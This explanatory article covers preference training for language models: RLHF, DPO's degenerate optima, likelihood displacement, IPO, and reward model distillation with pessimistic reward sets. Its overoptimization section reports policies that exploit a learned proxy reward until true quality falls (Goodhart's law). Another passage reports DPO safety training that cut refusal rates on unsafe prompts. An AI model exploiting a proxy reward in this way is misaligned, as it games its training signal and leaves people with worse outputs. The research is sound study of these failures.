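# Reward model distillation as a remedy for degenerate solutions in direct preference optimization

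## How language models are trained on human preferences, with and without a reward model

Reward model distillation is a method for training language models on human preferences that combines parts of two older methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on human judgements, without a reward model. Distillation also uses a reward model, but it replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training, in which the language model learns to match the reward model's scores. The argument for distillation is that DPO's training objective can favour useless models.

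### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers train a language model on human preferences after two earlier stages. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. But demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

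The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A preference dataset contains many such records, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, but no reason for the choice. This annotator may have preferred GPT-4's answer for the correct name, the caution or simply the greater length, and a model trained on the pair could learn to favor any of the three.

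To get from choices to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

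If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%, but no finite lead makes it 100%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so preference data can only show differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The basic model also treats all annotators as sharing one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real disagreement among annotators can bias the estimated rewards.

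### The two stages of RLHF

The first stage of RLHF fits the reward model. Developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until the recorded preferences become as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. In symbols, they minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

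In the second stage they train the language model against this score. The literature calls the language model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from the fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

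The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. The objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over responses sampled from the policy, so it grows when the policy gives high probability to text that is very unlikely under the reference policy. The forward KL averages over responses sampled from the reference policy and grows when the policy gives them very low probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy.

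The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of responses, and its scores become unreliable on very different ones. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Sampling text involves discrete choices, so developers cannot simply differentiate the expected reward through the sampled tokens. They use reinforcement learning instead, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them and changes the policy by a limited amount. This process, called online training, needs new samples throughout and usually another network to estimate expected reward, in addition to the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

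### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the observation that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Dividing the RLHF objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation, for each prompt, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution that takes the reference policy, multiplies each probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

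$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. A smaller $\beta$ makes this policy more sensitive to differences in reward. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

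The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, and asking that the observed preferences be likely, yields the DPO loss. If $q_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the loss is

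$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log q_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log q_\theta$, or $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Their proof does not establish which policy will result from training on a finite set of preference pairs.

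Each DPO training step computes the log-probabilities of two responses under two models and updates one of the models. The responses come from a fixed dataset, so the training is offline.

### One pair in numbers

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, and a reference policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.002 and the rejected one 0.01. Real responses have many tokens and far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios. The table shows the loss calculation for this pair at the starting point and for two policies that training might reach.

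| Policy | Probability of preferred | Probability of rejected | Implicit reward, preferred | Implicit reward, rejected | Modelled chance of the observed preference | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| A | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.069 | −0.230 | 57.4% | 0.555 |
| B | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | −0.161 | −0.461 | 57.4% | 0.555 |

Policy A has doubled the probability of the preferred response and cut that of the rejected one to a tenth. This multiplies the odds between them by 20, but the modelled preference reaches only 57.4% because $\beta$ shrinks every log-ratio tenfold. Reaching 95% would require multiplying the odds by about six trillion. Policy B has exactly the same loss as policy A, even though it has cut the probability of the preferred response to a fifth of its starting value.

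The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the modelled probability that the rejected response is better. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 for policy A, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

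### Overoptimization and Goodhart's law

Any reward learned from limited data only approximates what people want. Optimizing a policy too far against such a reward lowers the true quality of its outputs, a problem called overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Studying the effect with human judges takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this "gold" model, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted the form $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square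 root of the KL divergence from the starting point and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. More preference data gave better gold scores and a milder decline. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward is based on. Using a simplified model of selecting among responses, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.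 Because of the logarithm, collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only a fixed amount to the useful divergence.

Overoptimization occurs in DPO even though there is no separate reward model to exploit, a question DPO's inventors had left open. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under looser KL constraints, the models often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

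### The dispute over the reward model

DPO's defenders first point to how little it needs. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, call it "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". It uses a classification loss on stored pairs, with no sampling during training and hardly any tuning. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that dropping the reward model and the online optimisation makes experiments easier and cheaper. This mattered a good deal when DPO appeared in May 2023, because many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most openly available "aligned" models had only had supervised fine-tuning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the same material, Lambert credits DPO-trained models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 with opening up post-training research that autumn.

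Critics answer that the discarded reward model was useful. Because it is trained before the policy, developers can first test it on held-out comparisons, regularise it, or train several and see where their scores differ. They can also use it to score new responses, even to prompts that no annotator has seen. Anyone with the policy and the reference model can compute DPO's implicit reward, but that reward depends on the same network that writes the responses, so changing one changes the other.

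Some evidence suggests that explicit and implicit rewards also generalise differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attributed the difference to implicit rewards depending more on the particular tokens in a response, which often makes them less accurate at ranking paraphrased or translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones, or better, when the subject changed to mathematics or code. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found explicit preference models more accurate than DPO's implicit one on newly generated responses. Liu and colleagues favour an explicit reward model when data are scarce or the modelling assumptions are doubtful, and DPO when the policy is expressive enough to capture the preferences.

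*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, by Adam Fisch, Jacob Eisenstein and six colleagues at Google, combines an explicit reward model with the supervised training used in DPO. They posted the paper in May 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in February 2025. They argue that DPO tends to overfit its preference pairs, with implicit rewards that drift towards infinity, and that an explicit reward model can limit this. They train the policy so that its implicit reward matches the explicit model's scores. Because any one reward model may be wrong, they also propose optimising against a family of them, chosen so that at least one is likely to be a reasonable proxy for human preferences.

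## Proofs that DPO can favour useless models

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and it keeps falling however wide that gap becomes. Fisch and colleagues used this to prove that, on finite data, some policies that minimise the loss almost never produce the preferred responses.

### Which policies minimise the loss

The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one preference pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response (Assumption 1). It also leaves out the prompt, so a policy is just a list of probabilities. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$ over the pairs, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the implicit rewards in pair $i$. Because the pairs share no responses and no parameters, each gap can take any value regardless of the others. Each term of the loss is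 positive at any finite gap and approaches zero only as the gap grows without limit. Every global minimiser must therefore have an infinite gap on every pair, whatever the value of $\beta$ (Proposition 1).

Corollary 1 restates the result in terms of probabilities. If the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the gap is infinite exactly when the rejected response has zero probability and the preferred one has more than zero. A policy therefore minimises the loss if and only if it never produces a rejected response and gives every preferred response some positive probability. In the running example, a policy could do this by never answering "Jacob Zuma" and giving GPT-4's answer once in a trillion attempts. The rest of its probability could go to text that no annotator has seen. A real network never outputs an exact zero, so it can only approach such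 a policy.

Here the coefficient $\beta$ affects only how fast the policy drifts from the reference policy, although it is meant to keep the two close. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the odds is enough to reach the same loss. To reach a loss of 0.01 on one pair, training must multiply the odds by about 100 when $\beta$ is 1, but only by about 1.6 when $\beta$ is 10. As the loss falls, its gradient shrinks and the policy moves more slowly, but the gradient never reaches zero, so the odds keep growing.

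Suppose the reference policy gives both responses in a pair the same probability. Policy A gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.3. Policy B gives them 0.001 and 0.000000001, and puts the remaining probability on unseen text.

| $\beta$ | Loss of policy A | Loss of policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.659 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | about $10^{-60}$ |

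Policy B has the lower loss in every row because it makes the preferred response a million times as likely as the rejected one, while policy A makes it only twice as likely. The loss has no term for the remaining 99.9% of policy B's probability, so it would be the same whether the unseen text was good answers or gibberish.

Assumption 1 is more realistic than it looks, because most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, while the models have billions of parameters. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues had already pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that a few labels can make a preference look certain when it is not. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. An explicit reward model fitted to the same labels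 also has infinite optimal scores. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise them, and that this keeps the resulting policy closer to the reference.

### How probability reaches unseen text

Corollary 1 does not show that training would arrive at a policy like B. Under Assumption 1, ordinary gradient descent from the reference policy would not move probability towards unseen text in this way, because each step raises the parameter of a preferred response, lowers that of a rejected one and does not change those of unseen responses. No unseen response can therefore become more likely relative to a preferred one. In a language model, however, the same weights produce every response, so an update for one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses.

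Fisch and colleagues analysed this effect in a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and scores a response by adding up one parameter per token. In an example with three tokens, a, b and c, and two-token responses, "a b" is preferred to "a c". The token a appears once in each response, so its parameter cancels out of the loss. Gradient descent leaves it unchanged, raises the parameter of b and lowers that of c by the same amount. The table starts from equal probabilities for all nine possible responses.

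| Parameter shift | "a b" (preferred) | "a c" (rejected) | "b b" (unseen) | Upper bound on "a b" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 | 0.050 |

The preferred response's probability rises and then falls, while the unwanted response "b b" ends up with 90% of the probability. The loss decreases throughout.

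Proposition 2 concerns only the last column. It shows that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training, which is weaker than showing that the probability itself falls at every step. The paper also says that the bound falls strictly whenever the two responses differ in the counts of more than one token, but this condition is not quite sufficient. For example, if "b b" is preferred to "c c", the bound stays at 1 and the preferred response's probability rises towards 1.

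By Proposition 3, the probability moves to a response that repeats the token whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. In the example, the ratio of the probability of "a b" to that of "b b" shrinks as $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the parameter shift. The decline is fastest when the preferred and rejected responses are nearly alike, because most of the preferred response's tokens then cancel out and the loss does not raise their probability.

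### Early stopping and conflicting labels

These results all concern simplified models, and Proposition 1 and Corollary 1 describe only the policies that minimise the loss. Developers stop training long before reaching that minimum, often after a single pass through the data. Stopping early limits the damage, but Fisch and colleagues note that the same stopping time applies to every pair. By the time the model has learned from pairs with clearly different responses, it may already have degraded on pairs with similar ones. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, call early stopping and lower learning rates ad hoc remedies.

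The optimal gap is finite when a pair is labelled repeatedly and the labels disagree. If four of five annotators prefer one response, the loss on that pair is lowest when the modelled preference is 80%. This changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of 4 when $\beta$ is 1, but by about a million when $\beta$ is 0.1. Such repetition is rare, and many single labels are nearly random. Nath and colleagues found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset.

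A finite gap still leaves the total probability of the two responses undetermined. In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues considered three responses and two conflicting labels, one for the first response over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two responses minimises the DPO loss. A policy that gives almost all its probability to the third response also minimises it, as long as the first two are equally likely.

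*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the set of responses is finite, every response has a positive chance of appearing in the comparisons, and the preference probabilities are given. No dataset can cover every possible text in this way, so DPO's optimum remains ambiguous for language models.

### Measured falls in the probability of preferred responses

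The probability of preferred responses also falls in real models, as the bag-of-words model predicts. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues reported this in *Smaug* (2024) and suggested that pairs differing by only a few edits were a cause. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss decreases. They call it benign when the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

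Their simplest experiment ruled out most of the usual explanations, such as long responses or interference between training examples. They trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went mainly to variants such as "yes", which is harmless.

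The mechanism resembles the one in the bag-of-words model. A language model represents each token by a vector, and a DPO step favours tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtraction removes what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most of a set of unsafe prompts, sampled two answers to each prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so DPO often trained the model to prefer one acceptable response to another. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test prompts.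 Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representations prevented the fall. This is the strongest evidence that displacement can do serious harm, because refusal was the training's only goal.

Displacement does not always lower quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that as the average implicit reward of preferred responses fell on held-out data, summary quality first improved and then declined. They explained the initial fall in reward by noting that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO begins. These responses then resemble samples from the reference policy, so their average log-ratio is roughly the negative of the forward KL divergence. This average starts at zero and must fall as the policy moves away from the reference.

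DPO does not always lower the likelihood of preferred responses. When Razin and colleagues trained models on 512 UltraFeedback pairs with the least similar responses, the preferred responses became more likely. Some researchers have nevertheless concluded from the findings above that the decline is inevitable, according to the review in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

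Later measurements show how persistent the decline can be. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest to the conditions of the proofs, with GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 epochs on just 100 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Epoch | Mean log-probability, preferred | Mean log-probability, rejected | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
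| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap was still widening long after the model had learned the order of most pairs, as one would expect from Proposition 1. The preferred responses lost 61 units of log-probability, so a typical one became less likely by a factor of more than $10^{26}$, spread over all its tokens. One cannot tell from these figures which responses became more likely.

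Once a preferred response starts to lose probability under DPO, it seldom recovers. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% under SquaredPO, a variant that strengthens the regularisation on a response as its probability drops. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the decline also occurs on test data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, probability concentrated on outputs in which the model was already confident, while preferred and rejected responses both became less likely.

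Developers can at least watch for the problem. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that carry out customer-service tasks. It found that the reward gap and the accuracy on preference pairs were worse guides to choosing a checkpoint than whether preferred responses had become more likely than under the reference model. A model could have a large reward gap even when training had suppressed behaviour that was correct before.

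### IPO and its finite target

Before reward model distillation, the best-known remedy was identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in the paper that diagnosed DPO's weak regularisation. They showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds go to infinity as a preference approaches certainty, so they can overwhelm any penalty. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred instead, which cannot exceed 1. The training loss for a pair becomes

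$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\tau)$ and rises again beyond it.

When there are two possible responses, the reference policy is uniform and one response is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives that response a probability of 1 at any regularisation strength. IPO gives it 0.99 when $\tau$ is 0.1, 0.62 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.51 when $\tau$ is 10. IPO also reverses the ranking of policies A and B from the earlier example. At $\tau = 1$ the target gap is 0.5, so policy A's gap of 0.69 gives a loss of about 0.04 and policy B's gap of 13.8 gives about 177.

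However, IPO constrains only the ratio between the two probabilities, not their size. A policy that gave the preferred response a probability of 0.00165 and the rejected one 0.001 would have almost no loss, even though more than 99% of its probability would be on unseen text. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique optimum when the data cover every response the reference policy can produce, and gave an example with infinitely many optima when coverage is incomplete.

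The experiments are consistent with both results. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and generally stayed closer to the reference policy. But when they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference in an artificial tree of choices, both IPO and DPO moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement under IPO in their single-token tests.

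Fisch and colleagues raise a different objection in Proposition 7, about chains of comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$, the reference policy gives all three the same probability, and $T$ is IPO's target gap. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts $y_3$'s score $2T$ above $y_1$'s. If we add the implied comparison, $y_3$ over $y_1$, its target gap is also $T$, so the three targets conflict. The best compromise separates neighbours by $\tfrac{2}{3}T$ and the two ends by $\tfrac{4}{3}T$. Extra evidence that $y_3$ is better than $y_1$ therefore reduces the gap between their scores. For a chain of $n$ responses, adding all the implied comparisons shrinks the total range from $(n-1)T$ to $2\tfrac{n-1}{n}T$, which stays below $2T$ however long the chain is.

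The responses keep their order, and the compression results partly from how the example samples its pairs. IPO's derivation assumes that annotators compare responses drawn independently from one distribution. If that distribution is uniform over the three responses, IPO's objective implies a gap of $\tfrac{4}{3}T$ between the first and last responses. The complete set of comparisons gives this gap, while the incomplete chain exaggerates it. The objection matters more for real datasets, which rarely contain every comparison, so IPO's scores depend on which pairs the annotators saw.

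## What the theory of distillation and pessimism guarantees

IPO gives every preference pair the same target gap. Reward model distillation gives each pair its own target, which is the difference between an explicit reward model's scores for the two responses. The loss that Fisch and colleagues minimise is the average over pairs of

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\beta\big[\log q_\theta(y_1)-\log q_\theta(y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

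where $q_\theta$ is again the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The loss is zero when the gap in the policy's implicit reward equals the gap in the explicit reward. If the reward model scores two responses almost equally, the policy barely changes the odds between them, whichever one the annotator chose. IPO is the special case in which every preferred response has a reward of 1 and every rejected one a reward of 0, with $\beta = 2\tau$.

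Training has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the preference data, with any regularisation that helps.
2. Choose pairs of responses. The preference pairs will do, but so will unlabelled pairs, because the loss does not use the labels.
3. Score every response once, before policy training starts. This can run in parallel and is much faster than generating new text.
4. For each batch, compute the log-probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, and update the policy to reduce the squared difference.

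The reward model can be larger than the policy, since nobody needs it after training.

Other groups arrived at nearly the same loss. According to Fisch and colleagues, Xin Mao and colleagues independently used it offline, without pessimism, in their work on value-based calibration (VCB), and Zhaolin Gao, Jonathan Chang and colleagues studied it online under the name REBEL. Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters offline and report in *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching* that REBEL reached twice DPO's reward margin. A wider margin is weak evidence of better answers, since DPO's margin can keep growing while quality falls.

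### Theorem 1 and its coverage condition

Theorem 1 states that a policy with the lowest possible distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward and the same $\beta$. The proof starts from the exact solution of that objective, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The implicit reward of $\pi^*$ differs from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, so its loss is zero on every pair. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair the data can contain, so the ratio between its probabilities for the two responses must be the same as under $\pi^*$. If the pairs cover all responses, these ratios determine the whole policy, because the probabilities sum to one. The reward must be finite and deterministic, but it need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

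The theorem's difficult condition is coverage, which requires any two possible responses to have some chance of appearing together as a pair. A chain of pairs linking all responses would be enough, since the gaps add up, but even that is hard to achieve because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The theorem also gives no rate at which the policy improves as the data grow.

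On a single pair, the loss determines only the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses. The table shows policies A and B from the comparison of DPO losses, along with two more policies, for $\beta = 1$ and a reward gap of 2. In this example, the reference policy gives each response in the pair a probability of 0.3 and all unseen text a total of 0.4.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen text | Distillation loss | Forward KL |
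| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.999 | 140 | 7.20 |
| C | 0.00739 | 0.001 | 0.992 | about 0 | 2.46 |
| D | 0.528 | 0.0715 | 0.4 | about 0 | 0.26 |

Policy B had the lower loss under DPO and now has by far the higher one. But policy C has almost no loss, even though 99% of its probability is on unseen text. Proposition 6 does not rule out policy C because it holds the preferred response's probability fixed and finds only the best probability for the rejected one. That probability is 0.0715 if the preferred response has 0.528, and 0.001 if it has 0.00739. The proof by Fisch and colleagues supports the claim that the gap stays finite and the rejected response keeps some probability. This is narrower than their conclusion that distillation avoids DPO's degenerate optima.

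Distillation needs no human labels, so developers can easily add pairs to reduce this problem. Pairing the preferred answer with a piece of gibberish would also constrain the probability of that gibberish, if the reward model scores it sensibly.

Developers can also add a forward KL penalty. Among all policies that match the reward gap in the table, policy D has the smallest forward KL, and it keeps the unseen text at exactly its original 40%. The forward KL goes to infinity if any response the reference policy can produce falls to zero probability, so the penalty directly counteracts the collapse of good responses. In practice, developers estimate the forward KL from a limited number of samples, so the penalty protects only the responses those samples cover.

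### Optimising against the least favourable reward model

Matching a reward model closely is little use if the model is wrong. Fisch and colleagues therefore consider a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

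Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes any constant by which two reward models differ. The reference policy then scores zero under every model in the set, so the policy with the highest worst-case score gets at least zero under all of them. If one of the models is close to what people want, the trained policy should be no worse than the reference policy.

This guarantee depends on the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. A small set might contain no good proxy for human preferences. If the set is very rich, some reward model in it will penalise almost any change, and the policy will hardly move from the reference. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward, but their theory provides no way to check whether a given set meets that description.

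Each reward model $r$ has an optimal policy $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. By Theorem 2, the one among these policies with the smallest forward KL from the reference policy solves the pessimistic, or worst-case, problem. The proof first swaps the maximum and the minimum, so that the best policy for each fixed reward is $\pi_r$. Substituting the implicit reward of $\pi_r$ for $r$ then cancels most of the terms and leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$, which is a forward KL even though the original penalty was a reverse one.

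For training, Fisch and colleagues relax the problem to

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The policy learns from whichever reward model in the set it currently matches best, while the penalty draws it towards the reference policy. In practice, the best-matching model is chosen separately for each batch. This version is called e-DPO when the set has several reward models and dp-DPO when it has one. Plain distillation, without the penalty, is called d-DPO.

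By Proposition 4, dp-DPO counts as pessimistic even with only one reward model. The dp-DPO solution also solves the constrained problem of Theorem 2 for a larger set, containing every reward function whose gaps differ from the model's by at most some $\lambda$ in mean square. The penalty weight $\gamma$ determines $\lambda$, so developers control the size of the set only indirectly.

A fourth variant, p-DPO, adds the same penalty to the ordinary DPO loss and needs no reward model. Its implied set contains all implicit rewards whose DPO loss is close to the minimum. Widening a reward gap from 10 to 20 lowers the DPO loss by less than 0.00005, so the set includes moderate rewards as well as very large ones, and the penalty favours the moderate ones.

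Proposition 5 gives p-DPO's optimum for one pair, again with the preferred response's probability fixed and with the penalty estimated from the two responses themselves. If $\gamma=\beta/\alpha$ with $\alpha>1$, the modelled probability of the observed preference at the optimum is $1-1/\alpha$. For $\alpha=10$ this is 90%, which requires changing the odds by a factor of 9 when $\beta$ is 1, but by about 3.5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum is finite, as in IPO, but can be extreme. Unlike IPO's loss, p-DPO's does not grow quadratically beyond the target. In numerical tests with three responses, adding the implied comparison did not perceptibly change p-DPO's solutions.

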